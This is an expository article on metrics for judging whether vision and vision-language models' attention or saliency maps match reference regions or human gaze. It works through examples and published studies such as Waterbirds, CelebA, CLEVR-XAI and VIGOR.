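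Gaze also depends on what the viewer is trying to do. In September 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two models with people on 4,887 photographs. Ten people had searched each image for an object such as a bottle, and ten others had studied it for a memory test. Zhang gave the models matching instructions, asked them to point to the places they would look, and turned the points into maps. When the object was present, the search map of Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had an average correlation of 0.73 with the gaze of people searching and 0.15 with the gaze of people memorising. The same map on the same image would therefore look excellent or poor depending on what the viewers had been told to do. (These correlations are not comparable with the 0.272 above, because Zhang pooled the viewers' fixations, which reduces the noise.)

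The effect remained when the object was absent, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.19. People looked where a bottle would probably be, and the model pointed to similar places. A mask for "bottle" would be empty in such an image, although the table is relevant to deciding whether there is a bottle. Zhang's main maps record a model's answers about where it would look, which may differ from the parts of the image it uses. Maps from the models' attention weights showed the same pattern but matched human gaze less closely.

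A reference based on gaze has to come from people doing the same task as the model. Even then, agreement may be low only because people tend to look at the centre and at other people, and the model's attention doesn't follow that pattern.

### Concepts without a clear region

Suppose the concept is a colour, "red", and the image contains a red truck. To get usable proposals, Chen and colleagues change the prompt from "red" to "red object", which makes the tools more likely to mark the whole truck, including its windows and tyres. They tell the verifiers to prefer the red parts, but the verifiers can only choose from the proposed masks. If the picture also contains a red sign that the mask omits, a model that attends to the sign will get a low score even though the sign is red. A high score doesn't show whether the model attends to "red" or "truck", because the two cover nearly the same region,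 as with blond and wavy hair.

For a relation such as "riding", Chen and colleagues may build the region from the boxes around the rider and the horse. Scene-level masks are large as a result. The peak of a random map falls inside them 17.3% of the time, compared with 4.9% for objects, so they cover about 17% of the image on average. Much of the evidence that someone is riding a horse rather than standing next to it is where the two meet, so a map focused there would leave most of the region uncovered. Chen and colleagues take poor coverage of scene concepts as a sign that models rely on a few diagnostic cues, but that may be what a good model should do. A map that peaks on the horse's head would also count as a hit, although the head provides little evidence of whether anyone is riding.

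The region that answers a question can also differ from the region that contains the evidence. Sahoo and Gkioxari give the example "Which suitcases can I take without disturbing the stack?" A correct mask marks only the removable suitcases, but finding them requires looking at the others to see what rests on what. A model that attended to the whole stack would score lower than one that attended only to the removable suitcases.

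If the concept is a whole scene, such as "kitchen", the region could be the entire image, but then every map scores 100%. Marking typical objects instead makes the score depend on which objects are chosen. A low score against a mask of the fridge, for example, could mean that the model recognised the kitchen from the cooker.

**An object recognisable from one part.** Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a second network to produce masks that keep the parts of an image a classifier needs and hide the rest. For animals, the masks often centred on the head. When they showed the classifier only the part of the image inside the "dog" mask, its average probability for "dog" was 57.6%, compared with 58.0% for the full image. For cats it fell further, from 72.8% to 60.6%. They scored their masks against outlines of whole objects, but acknowledged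 that this is the wrong target when the classifier needs only the face. If the head makes up 15% of the animal's outline, a map that covers exactly the head misses 85% of the reference region. The low score comes from the choice of region and doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake.

For a photograph of a train, all the attribution methods that Stalder and colleagues compared marked the tracks as important. They regard this as an unintended bias, which the classifier learned because most training photographs of trains show tracks. Tracks are real evidence for a train, especially a distant or partly hidden one, but the classifier will go wrong on a train in a museum hall or on empty tracks. Whether that matters depends on what the designers want the classifier to do. Marking the tracks as a second region would distinguish a classifier that uses the tracks from one that uses the sky,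 which a low score against the train's outline can't do. Bang and colleagues did something similar when they measured how often their maps peaked inside the coloured square.

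## Formulas that compare a map with a region

An overlap formula takes a map and a reference region and returns one number. The common formulas are several years old but still standard, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper on a relative of Grad-CAM, reports three of them. All three measure agreement with the marked region, not whether the model's output depends on that region, as *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out for two of them. They reward different kinds of agreement, so the same map can get a perfect score from one formula and a low score from another.

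Suppose an image has 16 patches and four of them show a bird, so the reference region covers 25% of the image. The attention weights on the bird are 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. An attention sink on a patch of sky has a weight of 0.30, and the other 11 patches share the remaining 0.20 equally, about 0.018 each. Deleting a sink can leave a model's answers unchanged, so we also compute each score without it, dividing the other weights by 0.70 so that they sum to one again. The bird patches then have weights of about 0.21, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.14.

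### The peak and the total weight

The pointing game checks only whether the highest point of the map falls in the region. In the example, that point is the sink, so the score is 0, and deleting the sink raises it to 1. Over many images, the score is the percentage of hits. Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that treats different kinds of map fairly, so the pointing game does not require a map to cover the whole object and needs very little processing of the map. But the score depends only on where the peak is, so it would still be 0 if the sink had a weight of 0.16, barely more than the best bird patch.

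Small rules can also decide what counts as a hit. *There and Back Again* (2020) accepts a peak within 15 pixels of the object, which is nearly the width of a patch in a standard vision transformer. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the evaluation library Quantus handles ties by recording a hit if any pixel with the highest value lies in the region. In an attention map on a 14 by 14 grid, hundreds of pixels or more share that value, so the map scores a hit even if only one corner of the highest-valued patch touches the object. LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that give whole segments of an image a single value, lost most of their advantage when the test picked one of the tied pixels at random.

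The mass share uses the whole map. If aₚ is the map's value at patch p and T is the reference region, then

mass share = Σₚ∈T aₚ / Σₚ aₚ

In the example, this formula gives 0.50 with the sink and 0.71 without it. It has several names. Liu and colleagues called it attention correctness, and Chen, Tan and Shen call it the target–global ratio. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced it as the energy-based pointing game. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduced it as relevance mass accuracy.

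The mass share depends on how researchers prepare the map. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) first rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. This subtracts the lowest value from every patch. Most patches are usually outside the region, so most of the mass this removes is too. In the example, rescaling raises the mass share from 0.50 to 0.60, a larger difference than the paper found among its six map-making methods, which ranged from 47.8% to 52.4%. Rescaling makes no difference if the map already contains zeros, as Grad-CAM maps often do. It does affect attention maps, because attention weights are always positive.

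Many gradient methods produce three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and some are negative. The mass share requires a single non-negative value per pixel, so Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the channels and reported the best one for each method and formula. That is a reasonable way to give every method its best chance, but doing the same when scoring models would inflate the scores.

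### Ranking and thresholding the patches

Rank accuracy, which Arras and colleagues also introduced, depends only on the order of the map's values, not their size. If the region contains K patches, rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest patches that lie in the region. In the example, the top four patches are the sink and three bird patches, so the score is 0.75, or 1 without the sink.

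A single sink can therefore take only one place, however large its weight. If it had a weight of 0.90 and the other weights shrank in proportion, the mass share would fall to 0.07 but rank accuracy would stay at 0.75. Several sinks can lower rank accuracy further. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four per image in the tests described earlier, and four sinks would take all four places here, reducing rank accuracy to 0.

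Intersection over union (IoU) compares the region with a set of highlighted patches H:

IoU = |H ∩ T| / |H ∪ T|

H depends on a chosen threshold, commonly half the map's maximum, which is 0.15 in the example. This threshold highlights the sink and two bird patches. Two patches are in both sets and five are in at least one, so the IoU is 0.40. If values had to be above 0.15 rather than at least 0.15, only the sink would qualify and the IoU would be 0. With a threshold of a third of the maximum, all four bird patches would qualify and the IoU would be 0.80. Deleting the sink lowers the maximum and so the threshold, which makes the highlighted set match the bird exactly, with an IoU of 1.

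Average precision avoids this choice by using every threshold. As the threshold falls, precision P is the share of highlighted patches that lie in the region, and recall R is the share of the region that the highlighted patches cover. Each gain in recall then counts in proportion to the precision at that point:

average precision = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

At a threshold of 0.30, only the sink qualifies, so precision and recall are both 0. At 0.15, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2. At 0.10, precision is 4/5 and recall is 1. The average precision is ½ × 0.67 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.73, and removing the sink raises it to 1.

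A related measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random patch in the region has a higher value than a random patch outside it. It is 0.92 in the example, because the patch in the region has the higher value in 44 of the 48 possible pairs. Sinks affect this formula the least, since one sink is only one of the 12 patches outside the region.

### Attention-IoU and mean-over-maximum

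Ordinary IoU and the pointing game both need a region with a definite inside and outside. Serianni and colleagues also wanted to compare one attribution map with another, for example to see whether a classifier's map for "wearing lipstick" resembles its map for "male". They therefore designed Attention-IoU, which accepts two maps with continuous values. When one of the inputs is a region, it becomes a map m with equal values inside the region and zeros outside. Both maps are on a scale where their values sum to one, so m is 0.25 on each bird patch. The formula is

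Attention-IoU = Σₚ aₚmₚ / Σₚ ((aₚ + mₚ)/2)²

The numerator measures how much the maps overlap, and the denominator is the squared size of their average. In the example these are 0.125 and 0.165, which gives a score of 0.76. Without the sink the score is 0.96. Identical maps score 1, and maps that do not overlap score 0.

Berger and colleagues divide the average attention in the region by the highest attention anywhere in the image:

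mean-over-maximum = (Σₚ∈T aₚ / |T|) / maxₚ aₚ

The average on the bird is 0.125 and the maximum is 0.30, so the score is 0.42. Removing the sink doubles the score to 0.83, because the maximum is then on the bird.

The next table adds a flat map, with the same weight on all 16 patches, and a map with all its weight on a single bird patch. Where patches tie, the scores for the pointing game and rank accuracy are averages over random tie-breaks.

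| | With sink | Sink deleted | Flat map | One bird patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mass share | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average precision | 0.73 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Attention-IoU | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mean-over-maximum | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.25 |

A flat map contains no information about the image, yet it gets a perfect mean-over-maximum score. That formula measures attention in the region only relative to the peak, so a model can improve its score by spreading its attention more evenly over the whole image. Attention-IoU gives the flat map the same score as the map on one bird patch. The flat map covers four times as many patches as the bird and the other map covers a quarter as many, and the formula penalizes both errors equally.

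Those two errors indicate very different things about a model. The map on one patch is correct for a classifier that needs only the beak, but only the pointing game and the mass share give that map a perfect score. Arras and colleagues object to IoU for this reason and write that neither of their own formulas has the problem. This is true of the mass share but not of rank accuracy, which cannot reach 1 unless every patch in the region ranks above every patch outside it.

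Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, object, conversely, that the mass share can be high when a map highlights only a small part of the target. Coverage matters to them because they want to find the whole region that belongs to a concept such as "hair". For an attention-alignment score, the mass share seems the better choice, because a sound model may need only part of the object. But it would not reveal a model that relies on too small a part, such as a bird classifier that uses only the colour of the beak.

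None of these formulas accounts for distance, apart from the 15-pixel tolerance in some versions of the pointing game. Attention on the patch next to the bird counts the same as attention in the far corner of the image. If an object fits into one patch, a map that is off by one patch scores as badly on the pointing game and the mass share as one that is far off.

### Measures from gaze research

When the reference is a record of where people looked, it is a map of densities and has no sharp edge. Researchers then usually take their formulas from the study of eye movements. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line relates the two maps' values. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) first subtracts the model map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then averages the result over the places where people looked. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the human map q with the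 model's map a as probability distributions:

KL = Σₚ qₚ ln(qₚ / aₚ)

KL divergence is 0 for identical maps, and higher values mean worse agreement. If people had looked equally at the four bird patches in the example, the correlation would be 0.47 with the sink and 0.96 without it. Removing the sink would also raise NSS from 0.81 to 1.67 and lower KL divergence from 0.71 to 0.36.

KL divergence heavily penalises a map that puts almost no weight on a place where people looked. A map with all its weight on one bird patch has an infinite KL divergence here, although it is entirely on the target. The maximum NSS depends on how much of the image people looked at. It is 1.73 if they spread their looks evenly over 25% of the image and 4.36 if they spread them evenly over 5%, so averages from different sets of images are hard to compare.

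Researchers outside gaze studies use some of these measures too. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package for testing attribution maps on time series, includes a version of NSS that averages over a marked region instead of fixations. It is also common to report several measures together. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used five to compare a convolutional network's maps with human gaze before and after retraining. By all five, the maps matched gaze less closely after retraining. The correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and NSS from 0.49 to 0.13, while KL divergence rose from 0.90 to 1.86. The choice of measure matters little when the results agree like this, but they can disagree when two maps differ mainly in a sink or in how spread out they are.

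### Region size and baselines

The flat map scores 0.25 on most formulas because the bird covers 25% of the image. It would score 0.50 if the bird covered half the image, so a mass share of 0.50 is no better than chance for a region of that size, but it is ten times chance for a region that covers 5%. The simplest baseline to report is therefore the region's share of the area, f.

Enrichment is the mass share divided by f. In the example, it is 2.0 for the bird and 2.9 without the sink. Berger and colleagues used enrichment to measure how strongly the border attracts attention. They also tried a version of their saliency score that divides by the image's mean attention instead of its maximum, which is the same as enrichment. The captioning network that Liu and colleagues tested in 2016 had an enrichment of only 1.19.

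Another correction is (s − f) / (1 − f), where s is the mass share. This gives 0 for an even spread and 1 for a map entirely inside the region. The two corrections can rank models differently. Suppose one model puts 15% of its attention on a region that covers 5% of the image, and another puts 80% on a region that covers 50%. The first model has the higher enrichment, 3.0 against 1.6, but the second scores higher on the second correction, 0.60 against 0.11. Enrichment cannot exceed 1/f, so no model can score above 2 on the larger region. Comparing models on the same regions is safer.

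Average precision has the same chance level as the mass share, and Baer's package offers a normalised version to remove the dependence on the region's share. The area under the ROC curve does not need this correction, because a flat or random map scores 0.5 on average whatever the region's size.

Attention-IoU needs a different baseline. Serianni and colleagues wanted a score that did not depend on size, because features such as eyes and hair cover very different areas. They proved that the score stays the same if the map and the region grow together, but a flat map still scores higher on a larger region. Its score is 4f / (1 + 3f), where f is the fraction of the image that the region covers. This gives 0.17 for a region that covers 5% of the image, 0.57 for 25% and 0.80 for 50%. If hair covered 30% of a portrait and the eyes 2%, a flat map would score 0.63 on hair and 0.08 on eyes. Such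 scores would not show that a model relies more on hair. Serianni and colleagues do plot the scores for uniform attention next to those of their face classifiers, so readers can check for this effect.

For formulas whose chance level is hard to derive, researchers can score random maps, as Chen and colleagues did in VIGOR. Kuroki and Yamasaki built this baseline into the score itself. They keep the top n% of a map's pixels, compute the IoU with the region, repeat this for every n, and take the area under the resulting curve. They then compute the same area for a random map and for an ideal one that ranks every pixel in the region above every pixel outside it. Their normalised region accuracy is

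(area for the map − area for a random map) / (area for an ideal map − area for a random map)

Even an ideal map has an area well below 1, because most values of n highlight too little or too much of the image. The table shows averages for the concept maps that Kuroki and Yamasaki's method, CE-FAM, produced for the ResNet-50 classifier.

| | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
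| Area, random map | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| Area, CE-FAM | 0.145 | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Area, ideal map | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| Normalised region accuracy, CE-FAM | 0.459 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.375 |

(The last row averages the normalised scores of individual images, so it does not follow exactly from the averages above it.)

Measured by raw area, CE-FAM seems more than twice as good at colours as at parts. This is because parts such as heads and legs cover less of the image than colours. After normalisation, it does slightly better on parts. Normalised region accuracy, like rank accuracy, uses only the order of the patches. In the 16-patch example, it is about 0.72 with the sink and 1 without.

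These CE-FAM scores are also higher because Kuroki and Yamasaki took four candidate maps for each concept and kept the one with the highest normalised region accuracy. When they used only the map that their method ranked first, the average over the four types of concept fell from 0.361 to 0.239. They chose maps for the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison between methods is fair. But the random baseline used only one map, and the best of four random maps would score above zero on average.

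Neither a random map nor the region's area accounts for where objects usually are. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the middle of the image does well on the pointing game, and Zhang and colleagues included this baseline when they introduced the game. Suppose the 16 patches form a 4 by 4 grid and the bird always occupies the middle four. A map that always peaks in the middle would score 1 on both the pointing game and normalised region accuracy without using the image. A random peak would hit the bird only 25% of the time.

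*There and Back Again* deals with easy images by reporting a separate score for difficult ones, where the target category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. But a small object can still be in the middle of the image. A stricter check is to score each map against the region from a different image. If the score hardly drops, it came from the overlap between where the model usually attends and where objects usually are.

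Size also matters within an image that contains several objects. *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (2025) studies programs that outline the objects that stand out in a picture. It proves that two common error measures, including the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, weight each object by its area. For a single image, the balanced F-measure always ranks maps in the same order as IoU, so IoU also favors larger objects. If one bird covers 90 patches and another covers 10, a map that highlights exactly the large bird has an IoU of 0.90, and one that highlights exactly the small bird has an IoU of 0.10. Scoring each bird separately and averaging the scores would weight them equally.

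### One name for two formulas

Papers also use the same name for different calculations. The pointing game has at least four variants besides the original:

- *Grad-CAM* (2016), the preprint that introduced the method of that name, computes maps for a classifier's top five predictions and lets a map reject a prediction if its highest value is below a threshold. The aim was to measure recall as well as precision.
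- *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) counts every point above a threshold instead of only the highest one, because earlier work had found the original too forgiving.
- *Abs-CAM* (2022) defines the score for a map as the share of its points that fall inside the bounding box.
- *A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (2020) reports an average IoU under the heading of the pointing game.

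On the 16-patch map, the original score is 0. The second variant, which counts all points at or above half the maximum, gives 0.67 because two of those three points are on the bird. The IoU at the same threshold is 0.40.

Attention-IoU has acquired a second meaning as well. Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, use the name for a score that they credit to Serianni and colleagues. They take the smallest set of patches that together hold at least 50% of the attention, and compute the ordinary IoU between that set and the region. In the example, the set consists of the sink and the two strongest bird patches, so the score is 0.40. The original formula gives 0.76. (Their printed equation asks for the lowest threshold that captures half the attention, which would always select the whole image. Their description in words requires the highest.)

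The 50% rule can give a map a lower score when more of its attention is on the bird. If half the attention is on the bird, at 0.125 per patch, and the rest is spread evenly over the background, all four bird patches are needed to reach 50%, and the score is 1. If the other half moves to the bird as well, giving weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22, the two strongest patches already hold 55% of the attention, and the score falls to 0.50. The original formula gives this second map a score of more than 0.99.

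The two versions also start from different maps. Serianni and colleagues use Grad-CAM, while Wu and Cai average the class token's attention over all heads and layers of CLIP's image encoder. On Waterbirds, Serianni and colleagues' least biased classifiers scored 0.72, and Wu and Cai report 70.0% for unmodified CLIP. Although the two scores have the same name and are almost equal, they are not evidence that the models attend to the bird equally well.

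## How well overlap scores track what a model relies on

To test whether an overlap score tracks what a model relies on, researchers need cases where they already know what the model uses. They can train a model on data with a planted cue, such as the coloured squares next to the digits, or design images in which only one object contains the answer. They can't be certain what a model uses in ordinary photographs, so a score measured on them needs other evidence to support it.

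### Raising the bias in Waterbirds

Serianni and colleagues rebuilt the Waterbirds training set at seven levels of bias, from 50%, where each bird was equally likely to appear on either background, to 100%, where every waterbird was over water and every landbird was on land. At each level, they trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and tested them on images where bird and background were independent. As bias rose from 50% to 100%, the average Attention-IoU between the Grad-CAM map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21.

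Accuracy lost 74% of its starting value and the score lost 42%, so the paper's claim that the fall in the score "almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease" in accuracy is wrong. Even matching percentages would be hard to interpret, because useless classifiers and maps can score well above zero. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, and a flat map has an Attention-IoU of 0.41 if the bird covers 15% of the image. A score of 0.42 could therefore mean that the map has almost no relation to the bird.

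Accuracy also did not fall steadily. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-18 and for a second network, EfficientNetV2-S, trained 10 times per level.

| Bias in training | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The experiment does support the weaker claim that overlap scores can distinguish classifiers at opposite extremes of bias. As the bias rose, both networks' maps overlapped less with the bird and more with the background. The scores of individual ResNet-18 copies had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.03, so the two extremes would be hard to confuse. But Waterbirds is an easy test, because the misleading cue fills the whole image outside the bird, so any weight that isn't on the bird is on the cue.

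### Blond hair, wavy hair and lipstick

Serianni and colleagues no longer found a strong correlation between overlap and worst-group accuracy when they moved to CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels. They compared the maps for 17 attributes with the part of the face that each attribute refers to, and grouped the images by combinations of the attribute and the label "male". "Wearing lipstick", for example, had fairly high worst-group accuracy but little overlap with the mouth. They suggest that the classifier relies on other signs of gender, since its outputs for lipstick and "male" had a correlation of −0.88. If so, the low overlap revealed a problem that worst-group accuracy did not. But nobody had deliberately introduced the bias, so the low overlap could also come from a faulty map.

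Serianni and colleagues found that their classifiers' outputs for blond hair and wavy hair had similar correlations with "male" (−0.35 and −0.38). But the map for blond hair overlapped more with the map for "male" (an Attention-IoU of 0.72) than the map for wavy hair did (0.65). To find out why, they retrained the classifiers on subsets of equal size, varying the correlation between the hair label and "male" from −0.5 to about −0.1. The overlap with the "male" map rose and fell with this correlation for wavy hair (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was about 0.78), but hardly changed for blond hair (τ was below 0.1).

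Serianni and colleagues infer that an unlabelled feature connects blond hair with "male", in which case rebalancing the labels would not remove the bias. That is possible, but they did not identify the feature. The manipulation also seems to have been weaker for blond hair. Judging by their plots, the correlation between the classifiers' outputs for blond hair and "male" varied only from about −0.40 to −0.25, compared with −0.60 to −0.20 for wavy hair, so there was less variation for the score to reflect. They also suggest that the labels for wavy hair may be less consistent, which would make its maps less useful.

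### Three smile classifiers with the same accuracy

Bang and colleagues planted a bias in CelebA. They selected portraits of people with black or blond hair and trained a classifier to detect smiles on a set where smiling went with black hair at a ratio of 100 to 1. On a test set with a milder version of the same bias, this classifier scored 93.6%, while a classifier trained on balanced data scored 91.8%. On a balanced test set, the biased classifier scored 66.2%. It was almost always right about the two common combinations of hair and expression, but its accuracy on the two rare ones was only 15% and 47%.

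The overlap scores revealed this without a balanced test set. The biased classifier's Grad-CAM map never peaked on the mouth, while the other classifier's map did in 26.3% of images. Bang and colleagues conclude that a developer can discover a bias this way without having to guess what it is.

Their next experiment casts doubt on that. They trained three more classifiers on the balanced data with the same set-up and measured how often each one's map peaked in different parts of the face.

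| | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Hair | Anywhere on the skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| Classifier B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Classifier C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Classifier B learned from balanced data, where hair colour didn't help, and its map hardly ever peaks on hair. But the map almost never peaks on the mouth either, so by that measure B looks as bad as the biased classifier. A low mouth score therefore means only that the map peaks somewhere else, either because the model is biased or because it recognises smiles in a different but reasonable way. Checking the hair region would probably distinguish the two cases, but a developer would first have to suspect that hair mattered.

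Classifiers A and B differ only in the randomness of training, but their mouth scores are 84 percentage points apart. Comparing one model trained with a new method to one trained with an old method can therefore mislead, because a gap that large could be pure chance. Some of the gap between A and B may also arise because the maps are coarse. Both classifiers use ResNet-50, which produces a 7 by 7 grid for a standard 224-pixel image, so moving the peak by one cell could take it from the mouth to the nose.

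Bang and colleagues suggest choosing a classifier like B when people may be wearing masks. This is good advice if B relies on the nose, but they did not test that by covering anyone's mouth.

### CLEVR-XAI and the choice of map

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI in 2020 because researchers disagreed about which maps to trust. They objected to judging maps on natural photographs because a classifier may legitimately depend on context. A map that highlights the grass around a cow could be accurate if the classifier uses grass. They therefore rendered 10,000 images of simple 3D shapes on a uniform grey surface, so that the background contained no useful information. Each image had 3 to 10 objects that varied in shape, colour, size and material.

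They wrote 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", each with a reference region covering the one object it asks about. Another 100,000 questions involved counting, comparison or spatial relations. It was less obvious which objects mattered for these, so they made several reference regions for each question, ranging from the objects it singles out to every object in the scene. The network they tested answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

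They then compared ten ways of making a map for this network. For four of them, the table shows the average share of the map's weight that fell on the target object, counting only simple questions that the network answered correctly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes its value back through the network, dividing it at each step among the neurons that contributed. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

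| | All questions | Most confident answers | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods. Scores also depended on the settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.27 instead of 0.71 when the blank was a black image. Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to pick the best settings for each method, so the scores in the table are higher than a researcher could expect on a new problem.

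The scores rest on the assumption that the network used the target object. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with only questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02. This small change supports the assumption, though a network may also have to examine other objects to rule them out. LRP put more than 90% of its weight on objects, so some of the weight that missed the target fell on other objects and may not be an error.

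CLEVR-XAI was designed to rank maps, but its results also matter for scoring models, because the same network answering the same questions correctly can score 0.49 or 0.85 depending on the map. Even with one map, the score changes with the size of the object. It is therefore risky to call a model badly aligned because its score is low, unless the map has already done well on a similar model. Grad-CAM's poor result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers, since this network had only four convolutional layers and compared pairs of image positions with the question. The Waterbirds results show that Grad-CAM can detect at least a large bias.

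Bang and colleagues also found that scores depend on the attribution method, in a study of 195 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average IoU with the object's box ranged from 0 to 0.2 for plain gradient maps and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues attribute this partly to the blocky gradient maps that image patches produce, and advise against comparing the two types. The choice of scoring formula mattered much less, since IoU and the pointing game ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.90).

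They also expected models with higher overlap to adapt better to new data, because such models should have learned more of what people use. They tested this by giving each model one example per category from CIFAR-100, a set of small images, and found no correlation. CIFAR-100 images usually contain a single object and little else, so relying on the background may not have hurt a model much.

### An unrelated concept as a control

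Another way to test a map is to request a concept that isn't in the image. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, did this for maps derived from CLIP. Their method, EZPC, multiplies CLIP's vectors by a learned matrix so that each resulting number corresponds to a named concept. Applying the matrix to each cell of a 7 by 7 grid gives a map for any of these concepts. They tested it on photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, with "a blue-gray body" as the matching concept and "a red face" as the unrelated one.

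| | Matching concept | Unrelated concept |
|---|---|---|
| Peak on the bird | 0.967 | 0.017 |
| Share of the map on the bird | 0.507 | 0.031 |
| IoU, top 10% of the map | 0.423 | 0.019 |
| IoU, top 20% of the map | 0.408 | 0.044 |

This control rules out one of the simplest ways to get a good score without using the concept. A map that highlighted the middle of every photograph, or whatever object stood out, would have scored the same for both phrases. Few tests of overlap scores include a control like this, although adding one takes almost no extra work.

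However, the control was an easy test. Unless the birds were tiny, a random peak would land on the bird more than 1.7% of the time, so the unrelated concept did worse than chance. This is probably because of how Ozdemir and colleagues make the maps. For each cell, they subtract the average over all concepts and set negative values to zero, which can leave an almost empty map for a concept absent from the image. "A brown body" would have been a harder control, because passing it would have required distinguishing a brown body from the blue one in the same place. A concept present in the image but not on the bird, such as a branch, would also have been informative.

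The test covers one species and two phrases that the researchers picked by hand, and apparently used about 60 photographs, judging by the figures. The reference region was the whole bird, so the scores cannot show whether the map for "a blue-gray body" falls on the body or the head. The maps also describe EZPC's approximation of CLIP, and that approximation chose the same species as CLIP in 84% of cases on the bird dataset.

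### Vision-language models on VIGOR

Nobody knows what the 26 vision-language models in VIGOR rely on, so their scores cannot validate the measurement the way a planted cue can. The scores were well above chance. The best average precision was 31.2, from InternVL3.5-14B, compared with 5.8 for random maps. The best pointing score was 38.7, from InternVL3.5-38B, compared with 5.7 for random maps. Larger models were not consistently better. In the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model had an average precision of 27.8 and the 27-billion-parameter model had 26.6.

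Textures, materials and shapes have the lowest average precision, and Chen and colleagues suggest that they are difficult for models to separate from their surroundings. But these regions are also the smallest, and random maps score lower on small regions. The table shows the average precision of InternVL3.5-14B next to that of random maps.

| | Colours and edges | Textures, materials, shapes | Objects and parts | Actions and relations |
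|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 39.2 | 17.7 | 36.9 | 34.2 |
| Random maps | 4.0 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| Ratio | 9.8 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 1.9 |

Actions and relations score by far the worst as a multiple of chance. If we instead measure how far the model gets from chance to a perfect score, textures are again the lowest, at 16% compared with 20% for actions and relations. So we can't tell from these data which kind of concept is hardest.

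Average precision also varied by layer. Across all the models, it was low on average in the early layers, peaked somewhat past the middle and dropped sharply near the end. This fits the finding in *SAGE* that attention depends on the prompt mainly in the middle layers. The main VIGOR scores average over every layer, so they include many maps that match the regions poorly. A model could score lower because more of its layers do something other than locate the concept, even if its best layers are as accurate as another model's.

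GPT-5.4 wrote the captions that all the models shared, and it had to mention every annotated concept. When eight of the models wrote their own captions, the mean of their average precision scores rose from 27.9 to 38.8, probably because models tend to mention things they can easily find. The ranking of the eight stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

The models rank differently when they are scored with Grad-CAM maps instead of attention maps. Chen and colleagues publish Grad-CAM scores for 23 of the models, and these have a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the attention scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a higher average precision than its predecessor Qwen2-VL-7B with attention maps (28.4 against 22.0), but a much lower one with Grad-CAM (11.8 against 19.1). At least one of these maps must be a poor guide to which model uses the right evidence, and we can't determine which one from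 VIGOR.

Chen and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had trained to locate objects in their answers, for example by giving coordinates. The models' average precision was only 0.2 points higher than before that training. Either the models learned to report locations without changing the evidence they use, or the evidence changed and the attention maps did not reflect it.

### The correlation with hallucination

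Chen and colleagues also compared the score with results on tests of hallucination, which here means describing things that are not in the image. Across 16 models, average precision on VIGOR had a correlation of 0.70 with the average score on three such tests. They interpret this as a sign that models with better visual grounding are less likely to hallucinate.

With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the correlation is probably real but could be weak. We would also expect a positive correlation if the score measured reliance on the right evidence.

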